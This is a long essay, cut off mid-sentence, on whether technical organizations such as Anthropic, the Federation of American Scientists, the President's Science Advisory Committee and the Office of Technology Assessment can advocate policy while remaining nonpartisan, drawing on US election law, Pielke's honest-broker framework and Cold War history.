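# Can technical organizations stay nonpartisan while advocating AI policy?

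## What "nonpartisan" means and how to tell whether it held

Scientific societies, standards bodies and technology companies often try to influence public policy while insisting that they take no party's side. In the United States this position is usually called "nonpartisan", and technical organizations have claimed it in debates from the control of nuclear weapons in the 1940s to AI regulation today. Opponents often dispute the claim. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude AI models, announced on February 12 a $20 million gift to a group that advocates AI safeguards. The company wrote of the group's aims: "These policies aren't partisan." Fifteen days later President Donald Trump, who was fighting Anthropic over military use of its models, called it a "radical left, woke company" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

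Anthropic was describing a list of policies and Trump was describing a company, so both could be right. A policy may have many supporters in each party while the organization promoting it draws its staff and money mostly from one of them. Judging such claims requires clear definitions, some election law and a way to check them.

### Four terms

An organization is nonpartisan if it does not act for or against a political party. It may still hold strong views on policy. An engineering society that lobbies for stricter bridge inspections whichever party controls Congress is nonpartisan.

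Bipartisan means working with both major parties, or drawing members or money from both. People use "bipartisan" and "nonpartisan" interchangeably. In February, Anthropic called Public First Action, a group it was funding, "bipartisan", and in July, when it announced a second $20 million, it called the same group "nonpartisan" (Anthropic, 2026). A list of founders and staff is enough to show that a group is bipartisan, but only its behavior over time can show that it is nonpartisan. A committee of Republicans and Democrats who have all fallen out with the sitting president and spend their time attacking the president's party would be both bipartisan and partisan.

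Issue advocacy means arguing for a law or policy without supporting or opposing a candidate, as when a company buys a newspaper advertisement asking Congress to fund AI testing. Electoral advocacy means endorsing, funding or opposing candidates, as when the same company pays for an advertisement asking voters to remove a senator who voted against the funding. A group can back candidates from both parties who agree with it, but in any single general election it usually helps one party's nominee beat the other's.

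### What US law allows

The main restrictions in US law concern candidates. Many scientific societies and research institutes are charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, which lets donors deduct their gifts. In return, they are "absolutely prohibited" from taking part, directly or indirectly, in any campaign for or against a candidate, according to the IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations*. A charity that breaks the rule can lose its exemption. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)*, Justin Chung's 2025 guide for members of Congress, traces the ban to a 1954 floor amendment by Senator Lyndon Johnson.

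Charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Those that choose a numerical test can spend 20% of their first $500,000 on lobbying and smaller shares of the rest, and they owe tax on anything above $1 million a year. Charities may also take positions on policy, hold candidate debates and register voters, as long as they don't favor any candidate.

The IRS reads "favor nobody" strictly. A charity that rates candidates has intervened in the campaign even if its criteria are nonpartisan, such as professional qualifications. A federal appeals court upheld that rule in 1988 against the bar association of New York City. An expert society therefore may not publish ratings of candidates' competence as a charity, even if it considers itself well placed to judge.

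Policy statements are harder to classify, because a charity can cross into campaigning without writing "vote for". According to Chung, the IRS looks at whether a statement names candidates or mentions voting, how close to an election it appears, and whether the issue already distinguishes the candidates. An organization can't control that last factor, so it can publish the same paragraph in two successive election years and run a legal risk only in the second, if candidates have begun to disagree about the issue in the meantime.

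Unlike a charity, a section 501(c)(4) organization, or "social welfare" group, may lobby without limit, and the IRS lets it do some campaign work as long as that is not its primary activity. Its donors cannot deduct their gifts, as donors to a charity can, but their names generally stay private. Trade associations (section 501(c)(6)) have much the same freedom to lobby and campaign. Some organizations pair a charity for research with a 501(c)(4) for lobbying, which the Supreme Court described with approval in 1983.

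Companies face different rules and may not give their own money to federal candidates. A company may set up a political action committee (PAC), which collects voluntary contributions from shareholders, executives, administrative staff and their families and gives the money to candidates. The Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024) says that each person may give the PAC up to $5,000 a year, and the PAC may give each candidate up to $5,000 per election. *Corporate PAC Operations, Part 2* (2025), from the Federal Election Commission, which enforces these laws, lists a lower limit of $3,500 per candidate per election for PACs that do not yet have enough donors or a long enough record.

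A super PAC, by contrast, can take unlimited sums from people, unions and companies, but it cannot give any of that money to a candidate. The FEC's *Basics for Beginners* (2026) lists corporate gifts to super PACs as an exception to the ban on corporate money. Super PACs date from 2010, when a federal appeals court held that the government could not cap gifts to groups that spend independently of campaigns. Both kinds of committee must report their donors, but if a 501(c)(4) gives to a super PAC, voters may learn the name of the nonprofit and never learn whose money it was. Neither kind may accept contributions from federal contractors, which constrains technology companies that sell to the government.

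Super PACs spend mostly on independent expenditures. The FEC's *Understanding independent expenditures* defines one as spending on a message that expressly calls for the election or defeat of a clearly identified candidate, without coordination with any candidate, campaign or party. The law does not limit this spending. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, a company can pay for such messages from its treasury. If it consults the campaign first, the spending becomes an illegal corporate contribution. On June 30, 2026, the Court struck down the limits on what parties may spend in coordination with their own candidates, according to the FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026). The ruling did not change how much people and PACs may give to a party.

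Apart from the ban on campaigning by charities, none of these rules requires anyone to treat the parties alike. A company PAC that sent every dollar to Democrats would be as lawful as one that split its money evenly. A charity may lobby, within its spending limit, for a bill that every Republican supports and every Democrat opposes. Legal form is therefore weak evidence of nonpartisanship, and an organization cannot rebut a charge of partisanship by pointing to its tax status.

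### Three tests

A better check is to look separately at the organization's conduct, make-up and reputation. Conduct covers whom it endorses or pays, whether it criticizes both parties for the same behavior, and whether its advice on a bill changes when the other party sponsors it. Make-up is who staffs, governs and funds it. Reputation is how supporters of each party see it, which surveys can measure. A rougher sign of reputation is whether officials of both parties still ask for its help.

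An invented example shows how the results can diverge. Every October for forty years, a Society of Dam Engineers has recommended federal dam inspections. It has members in every state, endorses nobody and forbids its officers to donate to campaigns. Then a Democratic presidential candidate puts the recommendation in the party platform, and the Republican candidate denounces it as a federal takeover. That October the society reissues its recommendation as usual. Its conduct has not changed, but polls now find that Republican trust in the society has dropped by half. Its lawyers are also worried about the IRS, because the society has just spoken up before an election on a subject that divides the candidates.

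An accusation of partisanship can also change the society's make-up. Some Republican members resign. Foundations with Democratic sympathies offer to replace the lost dues, and the society, short of money, accepts. Within a few years it fails the test of make-up as well, and a critic who calls it a Democratic organization can point to real evidence, some of which the accusation caused.

A bad reputation with one party, then, does not prove misconduct, since a politician can damage an organization's reputation with a speech regardless of what it has done. The reputation still matters, because inspection advice prevents few dam failures if half of Congress refuses to read it. A good reputation does not prove impartiality either, since a group with hidden partisan funding may look impartial until someone discovers the funding.

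### Whether neutral advice is possible

All of this assumes that an expert body can be impartial if it tries. Some scholars doubt that, and the disagreement predates the AI companies.

People who defend neutral advice can accept that experts have opinions. They claim that some questions, such as how far a river will rise when a dam fails, have answers that don't depend on those opinions. Whether to spend money on the dam or on a school is for voters and the people they elect to decide. An expert body can appoint a mixed committee to answer the question about the river, and publish its findings, methods and margin of error without recommending how to spend the money. The findings will sometimes please one party, but on this view the body is still neutral if it would have published the same findings had they pleased the other.

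The opposing case applies even to experts acting in good faith. Dotson's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* (2022) describes Yale political scientist Charles Lindblom's argument that no analyst has the time, information or value-free standpoint to determine the correct policy, so every analysis serves some constituency. Values also enter before anyone makes a recommendation. *Returning from the Brink*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out that when the science is uncertain, deciding how much evidence a claim needs before policy should rely on it is a value judgment. Two engineers might also agree on every fact about a dam, including a 1% chance that it fails in the next decade, but one calls it safe, which favors taxpayers, and the other calls it a hazard, which favors the people downstream.

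Lindblom's argument is hard to resist as a claim about values, but it does not by itself show that advice is partisan. Preferring the people downstream is a value, and it becomes partisan only if the parties divide over it, which on dams they mostly have not. A follower of Lindblom would answer that parties are coalitions built out of such preferences, and that they may later divide over a subject that does not divide them now. That seems right too, and it means that nonpartisanship depends partly on timing. An organization can still be nonpartisan, though not neutral, if it is open about its values, admits that they shape its advice, gives both parties the same advice and works for neither.

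In his 2007 book *The Honest Broker*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. sorts experts into four roles, a scheme that is now widely used. Pielke summarizes the roles in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, and the book illustrates them with a visitor looking for somewhere to eat. A pure scientist only describes a healthy diet. A science arbiter answers the visitor's factual questions. An issue advocate steers the visitor to one restaurant. An honest broker supplies information on all the restaurants and lets the visitor choose. (Pielke's "issue advocate" is broader than issue advocacy in election law, because it includes people who back candidates.) Pielke thinks brokering is best left to committees, because any one person has blind spots.

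Pielke considers open advocacy fundamental to a healthy democracy. He objects to a fifth figure, the stealth issue advocate, who pushes for a preferred outcome while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. The Society of Dam Engineers would fit the description if it announced that science requires federal inspections when its data showed only how often dams fail under several regimes. In *The Price of Partisan Advocacy by Science Institutions*, Pielke adds that an institution has more to lose by taking sides than a person does. A scientist who takes sides is using a citizen's freedom, but an academy or a journal draws its authority from a claim to serve the whole public, and it weakens that authority when it sides with one part of the public against another.

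Sheila Jasanoff, a Harvard scholar of how science and public life interact, thought Pielke's framework too simple in *Speaking Honestly to Power* (2008), her review of the book for American Scientist. Pielke separates "tornado politics", where everyone wants the same thing and needs only information, from "abortion politics", where no amount of information will produce agreement. Jasanoff replied that the boundary between them moves. Burning carbon was once a matter of lifestyle, but knowledge about the climate led many people to think governments should restrict it. She also argued that the public does not always benefit from having more options. Britain's Warnock Commission narrowed the options in 1984 by proposing that embryo research stop at 14 days, and this limit made a bitter dispute governable. Her deepest objection is that collecting and organizing information already involves values,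 so a broker who lays out "all" the options has made choices that the public should be able to inspect.

Pielke had already answered a version of this criticism in *Response to Lövbrand and Öberg*, where Sarewitz and Pielke (2005) agreed with other critics that facts and values do not separate cleanly, but replied that admitting this does little to help anyone find practical alternatives. That is fair, though Dotson does offer an alternative. He suggests that experts act as "thoughtful partisans" in Lindblom's sense, who are open about whose interests their work serves and use their expertise to help opposing sides find a step both can accept. His example is a Massachusetts institute that helps companies find affordable substitutes for toxic chemicals without first settling how dangerous each chemical is.

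Jasanoff's objection weakens the concept of the honest broker more than the concept of stealth advocacy. If nobody can lay out every option without making choices, a pure broker may not exist. But hiding those choices is still worse than showing them, and Jasanoff asked for similar candor when she wanted experts to disclose the limits of what they know. The debate suggests asking whether an organization that lobbies openly, including any company seeking a law about its own products, presents its preferences as preferences or as findings.

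### Why a change of administration is the hardest test

While a friendly party holds the White House, outsiders can't tell whether an organization is loyal to a policy or to the party, because either way it praises the government and officials return its calls. The difference is easier to see under a president from the other party. The organization then has to bring the same request to people who may have campaigned against it, and decide whether to criticize them for things it let pass under the previous administration.

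All three tests become harder at that moment. Staff an organization hired for their contacts in the old government become evidence that it is partisan. The new government controls budgets, contracts and appointments, and can use them to punish the organization for its ties to the old one. *The Strange New Politics of Science*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that partisans' trust in government tends to follow who holds the White House. For example, at several points in the 1980s and early 2000s, under Republican presidents, Republicans trusted the government more than Democrats did. A body that works closely with the government may therefore gain standing with one party's voters and lose it with the other's each time power changes hands.

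Until about the turn of the century, Republicans reported more trust in scientists than Democrats did. By 2024, the share of Republicans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists was 22 points below the Democratic share. A technical organization working with a Republican administration today therefore starts at a disadvantage that its predecessors in the 1970s did not face, whatever its own record.

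When power changes hands, an organization can become partisan by criticizing the new government for conduct it excused in the old one. It can also drop its position to please the new government, which amounts to acting for whichever party is in power and is harder to spot because it looks like tact. A changed position doesn't prove either fault, since the facts or the bill may have changed too. The test is whether the organization can give a reason for the change that would have applied equally under the previous president. An organization that has kept its position, staff and audience through a change from Democratic to Republican control still hasn't been tested by a change in the other direction.

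## Atomic scientists and presidential advisers, 1945–1973

Within three months of the bombing of Hiroshima, physicists who had built the atomic bomb were in Washington lobbying against the government's plan to control it. They are the closest precedent for AI developers who ask for regulation of what they are building. Some of them later advised four consecutive presidents, two from each party, until the last abolished their committee.

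### The May–Johnson bill

In October 1945 Congress took up the May–Johnson bill, which the Army had helped to draft and President Harry Truman had approved. It would have put all atomic work under a commission of part-time members, both military and civilian, and punished violations of its secrecy rules with up to ten years in prison.

*The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's history, lists Ernest Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and (with misgivings) J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory, among the senior scientists who found the bill acceptable. Many of their junior colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did not. They had tolerated military control during the war, but they thought peacetime research needed free exchange. The science writer Daniel Garisto, in a history for the American Physical Society, summarizes their case as three claims: civilians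 should control atomic energy, secrecy would damage science, and the weapons themselves needed international control.

The War Department had asked the scientists to keep quiet after Hiroshima, but the bill prompted them to speak out. By October 31, people from every major Manhattan Project laboratory had met in Washington to found the Federation of Atomic Scientists, which soon became the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). The founders were young. *The Natural Business of a Scientist*, an undergraduate thesis on the movement (Drueding, 2004), counts 23 delegates at the Washington office that November, only six of them 35 or older. The four main sites agreed to send people to meet senators three times a week. Others wrote for newspapers and lectured to citizens' groups. Their allies included the League of Women Voters and the CIO, a labor federation, according to The National WWII Museum's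 *The Atomic Energy Act of 1946*.

The atomic scientists' methods were not always candid. The physicist Edward Condon and Leo Szilard, a Chicago colleague, went from office to office explaining the bomb to officials who knew almost nothing about it. In Weiner's *Interview of Edward Condon* (1973), Condon recalled that friends in the Chicago group sent telegrams to Senator Brien McMahon of Connecticut, who chaired a new committee on atomic energy, urging him to hire Condon as its scientific adviser. They meant the telegrams to look like independent opinions from around the country, and McMahon hired him. Condon also admitted that the movement's main slogan, civilian against military control, simplified the dispute, since the May–Johnson commission would have had civilians on it too. He was mainly worried that part-time commissioners would rubber-stamp whatever General Leslie Groves, the Manhattan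 Project's commander, wanted.

None of this helped one party against the other. A Democratic administration backed the bill, and a Republican senator, Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan, stalled it with a parliamentary maneuver. Truman withdrew his support before the end of November.

### What the McMahon Act kept and lost

McMahon, a Democrat, introduced a substitute on December 20, 1945. According to the Nuclear Museum, he had at first tried, with the scientists' help, to shut the military out of atomic energy altogether. His bill provided for full-time commissioners and encouraged the spread of scientific information. Groves objected to its weak security provisions and the small role it left for the military. He also thought that more eminent people would serve if the work were part-time.

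A spying case in February 1946 strengthened Groves's side. Congress tightened the secrecy provisions, and the House voted to put a military representative on the commission. Vandenberg and other senators refused to accept one, and Time reported that the House backed down in conference. The act that Truman signed on August 1 created an Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) of five civilians and left the military a liaison role. It also set heavy punishments for distributing nuclear secrets. This was one of several late changes that, according to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, thwarted some of the scientists' goals. Wendell Furry, a Harvard physicist just back from lobbying in Washington, called the bill "terrible but not as bad as it might have been" in The Harvard Crimson's *Furry Fears Military Control in Atomic Bill*.

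The scientists failed completely to achieve international control, which Drueding thinks was the goal they most wanted and least understood how to pursue. They advised policy groups and published a widely read book, *One World or None*. A plan they liked went to the United Nations, where negotiators deadlocked within a few years. Lobbying had worked in Congress because a few dozen people could visit the relevant senators every week. Nobody could do that in Moscow, and American public opinion had little influence on foreign governments.

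The campaign also blurred the line between expertise and preference. Physicists could say with authority that other countries would learn to build a bomb, but whether a general should run the laboratories was a political question. They knew the laboratories better than most people did, but had no special knowledge of government. Critics asked the scientists to stick to established fact, and Drueding finds that they were unable or unwilling to. Under anti-communist pressure, members were later told in internal memos to label their political opinions as opinions. Drueding regards this as a retreat. Even if fear was the reason for the change, it was an improvement by the standard of Roger Pielke Jr., who objects to advocates posing as neutral experts.

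### Attacks on loyalty to the country

Opponents could accuse a politically active scientist of working for the Democrats or for the Soviet Union. The second accusation did far more damage, and nonpartisan conduct was no defense against it. A record of criticizing both parties can answer a charge of partisanship, but a spy could have the same record.

Condon's career shows how fast the political climate changed. In late 1945 the Senate took about five minutes to confirm him as director of the National Bureau of Standards. Robert Taft, a leading Republican, asked what the hurry was, but dropped his objection when McMahon mentioned national security. Within three years Condon was answering accusations that he associated with spies. He went through loyalty hearings at the Commerce Department in 1948 and 1952, under a program Truman had set up, and the House Un-American Activities Committee summoned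 him. In 1954 the government reconsidered his security clearance, and he lost his post as research director at the glassmaker Corning, though no one ever found him guilty of anything.

Both Democrats and Republicans pressed these inquiries. In August 1949 the Senate approved, by voice vote, an amendment from Joseph O'Mahoney, a Wyoming Democrat, requiring the FBI to investigate every holder of an AEC research fellowship, according to the *F.A.S. Newsletter* (1949).

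Party politics mixed with loyalty charges in the case of David Lilienthal, Truman's choice to chair the AEC. When opponents questioned his patriotism in 1947, Republican senators split, with Taft opposing him and Vandenberg supporting him. The Republican Henry Cabot Lodge Jr. called the accusations "without proof and without foundation", according to Time's *By Their Words*. Two years later another Republican, Bourke Hickenlooper, demanded Lilienthal's resignation over alleged mismanagement, and the FAS leadership held an emergency meeting to plan its response. The federation was in an awkward position because defending the civilian commission it had fought for now meant siding with a Democratic appointee against mostly Republican critics.

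Fear also changed the movement from within. In the summer of 1946, the executive committee of its public education arm fired the director, Daniel Melcher. The committee denied that politics was the reason, but Drueding cites FBI documents showing that it wanted to remove any possible communist influence. FAS's *Our History* lists nearly 2,500 members in 1948, but by 1950 financial and political troubles had all but ended the wider movement.

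Oppenheimer had supported the May–Johnson bill, stayed out of the movement and advised quietly from inside the government, but this protected him no better than public lobbying had protected Condon. He lost his clearance in 1954, when a special board voted 2–1 against him and the AEC upheld the verdict 4–1, citing "defects of character" (McMillan 2018, *The Ruin of J. Robert Oppenheimer*). The board's dissenting member called the judgment "a black mark on the escutcheon of our country." In *Not just Oppenheimer*, the physicist Frank von Hippel (2024) connects Oppenheimer's fall to his advice against building the hydrogen bomb.

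### Advisers to both parties, then a campaign for one

Three years later the government sought independent scientific advice again. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, and President Dwight Eisenhower responded by moving an obscure advisory group into the White House as the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC). Its members gave private advice that could check what the armed services and other agencies recommended for themselves. Zuoyue Wang's *Sputnik Moments* (2015) describes them as moderate and bipartisan. At least half were said to be Democrats, although Eisenhower was a Republican.

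The committee gave consistent advice on missile defense. After consulting PSAC, Eisenhower declined to deploy an antiballistic missile (ABM) system because he judged the technology inadequate. Senator Lyndon Johnson criticized the decision, and John F. Kennedy campaigned against it in 1960. Once in office, Kennedy got the same advice from his own science advisers and also refused deployment. Not every adviser stayed out of elections, however. Jerome Wiesner advised Kennedy's campaign while still serving on Eisenhower's committee, then became Kennedy's science adviser.

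In 1964 a much larger group, Scientists and Engineers for Johnson–Humphrey, formed to defeat the Republican presidential candidate Barry Goldwater, whose talk about nuclear weapons alarmed many physicists. Its booklet was called *The Alternative is Frightening*. The New Atlantis' *Looking Back* (2004) reports that a member of Johnson's family launched the group, and that it raised half a million dollars, registered 50,000 members, and paid for thousands of radio advertisements.

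Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey had a fair claim to be bipartisan. Its best-known members included George Kistiakowsky, who had been Eisenhower's science adviser, and its student section at Harvard used the word "bi-partisan" in The Harvard Crimson's *University OKs Pro-LBJ Group* (1964). It was also plainly partisan, since it existed to elect one party's ticket. At one Harvard-area rally every speaker argued that Goldwater was unfit for the presidency, and Young (1964) noted in *Leading Scientists Support Johnson* that the speakers had no one to convince. Thirty-eight of the group's leaders, ten of them Nobel laureates, came to the White House to pledge their support. In his *Remarks at a Meeting of "Scientists and Engineers for Johnson-Humphrey"* (1964), Johnson told them that "Science transcends partisanship" and promised that American science would remain second to none.

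Fear of nuclear war was probably the main motive, but it wasn't the only argument. A pro-Johnson appeal in Chemical and Engineering News (1964) contrasted the president's support for medical research with Goldwater's general opposition to federal spending. Readers who depended on federal grants had a stake in that comparison, so a Republican could reasonably see the campaign as an industry backing its funder.

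By 1966, the physicists who had supported Johnson in 1964 had largely repudiated his administration, according to Physics Today's *Physicists and the elections*. The science journalist Daniel Greenberg, quoted in The New Atlantis, found that the campaign left some participants doubting whether science should take part in partisan politics.

### Missile defense and the supersonic transport

Johnson owed the scientists something, but he overruled them on missile defense. In 1967 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, brought to the White House everyone who had served as presidential science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research. All except John Foster, the research director at the time, advised against an antiballistic missile system. Then Richard Nixon, preparing to run for president, threatened to campaign on the issue. Four days later McNamara announced a "light" system to defend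 against Chinese missiles.

The physicists Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel write in *Advice and Dissent* (1974) that McNamara cited the experts' opposition to a heavy system against Soviet missiles but left out that all of them except Foster also opposed the light one. Some advisers, including Hans Bethe, stopped relying on private channels. In March 1968, Bethe and Richard Garwin published a *Scientific American* article that Garwin calls a public summary of their work on PSAC panels in *My Seven Decades of Science "Advising"*.

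The public dissent began under a Democrat. It grew under Nixon, who announced a revised system called Safeguard on March 14, 1969, and consulted PSAC three days later. Former science advisers to Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson testified against it in the Senate. PSAC's sitting members opposed Safeguard almost unanimously, but the administration asked all of them to keep their views confidential except Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a limited deployment.

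In 1970 Foster told senators that a panel he had chosen, which included opponents of Safeguard, had reported that the equipment would do the job. Two members, Sidney Drell and Marvin Goldberger, wrote to the subcommittee that the panel had taken no such position. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", because it made no sense from any direction. The report, which the Pentagon released a month later, showed that the panel thought a more cost-effective defense of American missile bases was possible.

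PSAC's experts had made a similar point in private. In a White House memo, *PSAC Strategic Military Panel Comments on Minuteman ABM Defense*, Lynn (1970) told Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, that the panel's chairman considered Safeguard's components inferior to alternatives the Army was studying for the same purpose. This is good evidence that the public critics were not inventing technical objections to hurt a Republican president.

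The supersonic transport, a planned airliner, caused a similar quarrel. Garwin led a review of it for Nixon in March 1969, and the administration withheld the report. When a Democratic congressman described the report as "highly critical", Nixon's science adviser, Lee DuBridge, objected. Primack and von Hippel believe DuBridge meant to mislead the congressman. Garwin later testified before Congress, which ended the program's funding in 1971.

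A president can fairly object that advisers are of little use if they may testify to the Senate the next month against the policy they were consulted about, and that frank advice depends on confidentiality. Von Hippel and Primack (1972) made the opposite complaint in the journal Science, that the executive branch exploited its scientific advisers for political advantage while concealing much of what they had said. On the ABM record, the scientists have the stronger argument, because an administration that quotes its advisers in public can't reasonably expect them to stay silent when it misquotes them. This defense is weaker for Garwin and Bethe's 1968 article, which also criticized policy using knowledge gained as advisers.

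### Why Nixon abolished the committee

PSAC's members learned of their dismissal in the fall of 1972 at a meeting about how to improve their relations with the president. Guyford Stever, the director of the National Science Foundation, arrived late and met the physicist Luis Alvarez coming out. "We've been fired," Alvarez said. The reorganization, which Nixon announced on January 26, 1973, also closed the White House Office of Science and Technology and gave much of its work to Stever, who soon became science adviser while still running the foundation. Congress, which had created its own Office of Technology Assessment the year before, did not respond within the 60 days it had.

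Accounts differ on why Nixon dismantled the science advisory system. One thesis, *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research*, attributes the decision to the public disaffection of leading scientists. Stever, in *In War and Peace* (2002), agrees that dissent over the ABM and the supersonic transport was an immediate reason, but calls it "simplistic" to treat the ABM as the whole explanation. He points to a decline that began under Kennedy, when a larger National Security Council staff took over the defense questions on which PSAC had built its reputation. That left the science office with a wider, vaguer agenda that included food and the environment. The office then lost Johnson's confidence over Vietnam.

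Some facts favor Stever's broader account. The same plan abolished the Office of Emergency Preparedness and the National Aeronautics and Space Council, neither of which had a part in the dissent. Membership dates from the American Institute of Physics show that many of the people Nixon dismissed had joined during his own presidency, including Daniel Patrick Moynihan, who had worked in his White House. By 1972, Nixon had largely solved any problem of holdovers loyal to the Democrats. This turnover also makes it hard to blame the dismissals on the Johnson campaign of 1964, though the campaign probably contributed.

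Stever was not a detached witness, since he worked for Nixon and inherited the committee's functions. But he also reports that the very name of PSAC was "anathema" in the White House, which is at odds with his own emphasis. Offices that are merely redundant don't usually provoke that reaction. Most likely, the dissent made Nixon want to be rid of the committee, and its long decline made it easy for him to act.

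### Conduct, make-up and reputation

The FAS campaign of 1945–46 was nonpartisan in conduct. The scientists fought a Democratic president's bill, relied on a Republican senator at crucial moments and worked for legislation rather than candidates. Sending disguised telegrams was dishonest, but it served no party. Scientists and Engineers for Johnson–Humphrey was partisan by design. PSAC is harder to classify. As a body it gave four presidents much the same advice on missile defense, which is very strong evidence of impartiality, but Wiesner and Kistiakowsky took sides in elections.

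Members of these groups leaned Democratic, probably more so over time. In 1966, officials of both national party committees told Physics Today that physicists would elect a somewhat more Democratic Congress than the public would. Appointments under Eisenhower and again under Nixon offset this lean on the President's Science Advisory Committee (PSAC), but Nixon abolished the committee in 1973 despite its mixed membership and his own appointees.

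PSAC survived the change from a Republican president to a Democrat in 1961 without much trouble, and lasted four years after the change back in 1969. It had not lost all its standing with Republicans. In August 1974, weeks after Nixon resigned, the National Academy of Sciences wrote to Gerald Ford's staff that most people who had studied the new arrangements thought them insufficient (Ford Library, 1974). Ford, also a Republican, signed a law in 1976 that restored a science office to the White House.

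## The Office of Technology Assessment, 1972–1995

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) while Nixon was getting rid of his science advisers. OTA opened in early 1974 to study new technologies for House and Senate committees, and it produced about 750 reports and papers before a Republican Congress closed it in 1995. Congress tried to secure the office's impartiality through rules, rather than relying on advisers' own sense of fairness as presidents had.

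### Rules for a neutral office

Legislators of both parties wanted the office because they depended on the executive branch for technical facts, including during the disputes over missile defense and the supersonic transport. Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, told the House in 1972 that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies."

An early version of the bill would have let the president name four members of the governing board. *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?* (Kunkle, 1995) describes how Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, persuaded the House to fill the board with legislators instead. Brooks's version gave the majority party three seats from each chamber and the minority two. Negotiators from the two chambers then settled on six senators and six representatives, half from each party. House Republicans had voted 79–76 against the bill,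 so about half of them opposed OTA from the start.

OTA's board appointed the director and had to approve every formal study. Most requests came from committee chairs, and according to The New Atlantis' *Science and Congress*, OTA also required the committee's senior minority member to agree. In *Reassessing the Office of Technology Assessment*, a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Warner (1984) counted 15 stages in a formal study. The staff convened a panel of 12 to 20 outsiders, some from industry, labor and consumer groups, to criticize the work in progress, and as many as 100 reviewers might comment on it. The staff could reject their criticisms, but the director had to report the main ones to the board, along with OTA's replies.

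Analysts then set out policy options and their likely effects without recommending any. In 1983, for example, a committee asked about lie detectors. OTA's staff reviewed the existing research and found no scientific support for using them to screen personnel. Five years later Congress strictly limited employers' use of lie detectors.

Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, called the office an "impartial 'honest broker'", close to the role Roger Pielke Jr. later described. The office also drew the objection that Sheila Jasanoff made to Pielke. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* cites Richard Sclove's complaint that OTA's work encouraged a belief in objective policy analysis and obscured the value judgments in each study.

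### Kennedy's board and the attempt to win Republicans back

OTA's board was evenly divided between the parties, but its first chairman, Senator Edward Kennedy, a Massachusetts Democrat, dominated it. Several board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff. In May 1977 the first director, Emilio Daddario, a former Democratic congressman who had proposed the office, resigned. Press reports claimed that Kennedy had forced him out to install a longtime aide. Both men denied wrongdoing. A week later Marjorie Holt, a Maryland Republican, quit the board, complaining that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation."

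The board then hired Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware, who ended the practice of placing aides. When a senator threatened to halve the budget, Peterson recalls replying, "I would rather have half the budget and a credible organization" than the reverse. Only two board members, one from each party, objected to the change. But Peterson was an ardent environmentalist, and his Republican affiliation did little to reassure conservatives. He left in early 1979 after a quarrel with Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican, over a list of proposed studies that included population growth and contraception.

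His successor, the physicist John Gibbons, was more cautious. Gibbons asked congressional committees every year what they needed, ended cost overruns and limited the office to answering requests. Even Warner, writing for Heritage, granted that OTA had "slowly won acceptance on Capitol Hill" under Gibbons. OTA also survived the Republican takeover of the White House and the Senate in 1981, though Democrats still held the House.

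### Three reports on missile defense

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan called for research into defenses that would make nuclear missiles obsolete. This became the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars". OTA commissioned a background paper on space-based beam weapons from Ashton Carter, an MIT physicist and former OTA employee who later became secretary of defense. A Republican senator and a Democratic senator asked for the paper in time for a hearing in April 1984.

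Carter concluded that a successful defense built on such weapons was too remote a prospect to guide "public expectation or national policy." The Pentagon asked OTA to withdraw the paper, citing "numerous errors." Gibbons sent it to three outside reviewers, who advised him to keep it in print. Warner dismissed all three as unsympathetic to missile defense. One of them, the physicist Charles Townes, had publicly opposed Reagan's program. Other critics accused Carter of exposing secrets, and Hatch asked the Senate Ethics Committee to investigate. Kunkle writes that the charges did not hold up.

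Warner's best complaint was about procedure. OTA's reputation rested on its review process, but its rules required a panel and board approval only for formal assessments, not for background papers. Carter's very controversial paper, which carried OTA's name, had neither and so skipped most of that process. It cost $29,700, just below the $30,000 that the director could spend without asking the board. Gibbons then read long passages of it aloud at the hearing, and many people took it for OTA's official judgment.

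The full assessment had the usual safeguards. The board had ordered it a month before Carter's paper appeared, and committees in both chambers had asked for it. Guyford Stever, who had been Nixon's science adviser, chaired a panel of 21. They included Carter, the missile-defense critic Richard Garwin, executives from Lockheed and Martin Marietta, and Frederick Seitz, who had co-signed a letter attacking Carter's paper. While the study was under way, Warner counted about four opponents of the program on the panel for every sympathizer. The staff wrote in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Ballistic Missile Defense Technologies* (1985) that they meant to "illuminate, rather than adjudicate" the debate. They laid out several possible research programs and reprinted statements by the administration alongside a list of articles by its critics. The Los Angeles Times' *Congressional Study Raises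 Questions on ‘Star Wars’* reported that a defense, combined with a new way of basing American missiles, could protect "a substantial fraction" of them from a Soviet first strike, a finding that supporters of the program could use.

Congress passed a law ordering a third study, on whether the system would work and survive attack. OTA delivered a classified version in August 1987 and then spent months negotiating with the Defense Department over what it could publish. The department refused to clear the last three chapters, on how an enemy might defeat the system. In the preface to OTA's *SDI* (1988), the staff protested that the department's position "stifles rational public debate". They judged that a first-phase system might destroy "anywhere from a few up to a modest fraction" of attacking Soviet warheads, even if development went extraordinarily fast. They doubted that anyone could test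 its software realistically.

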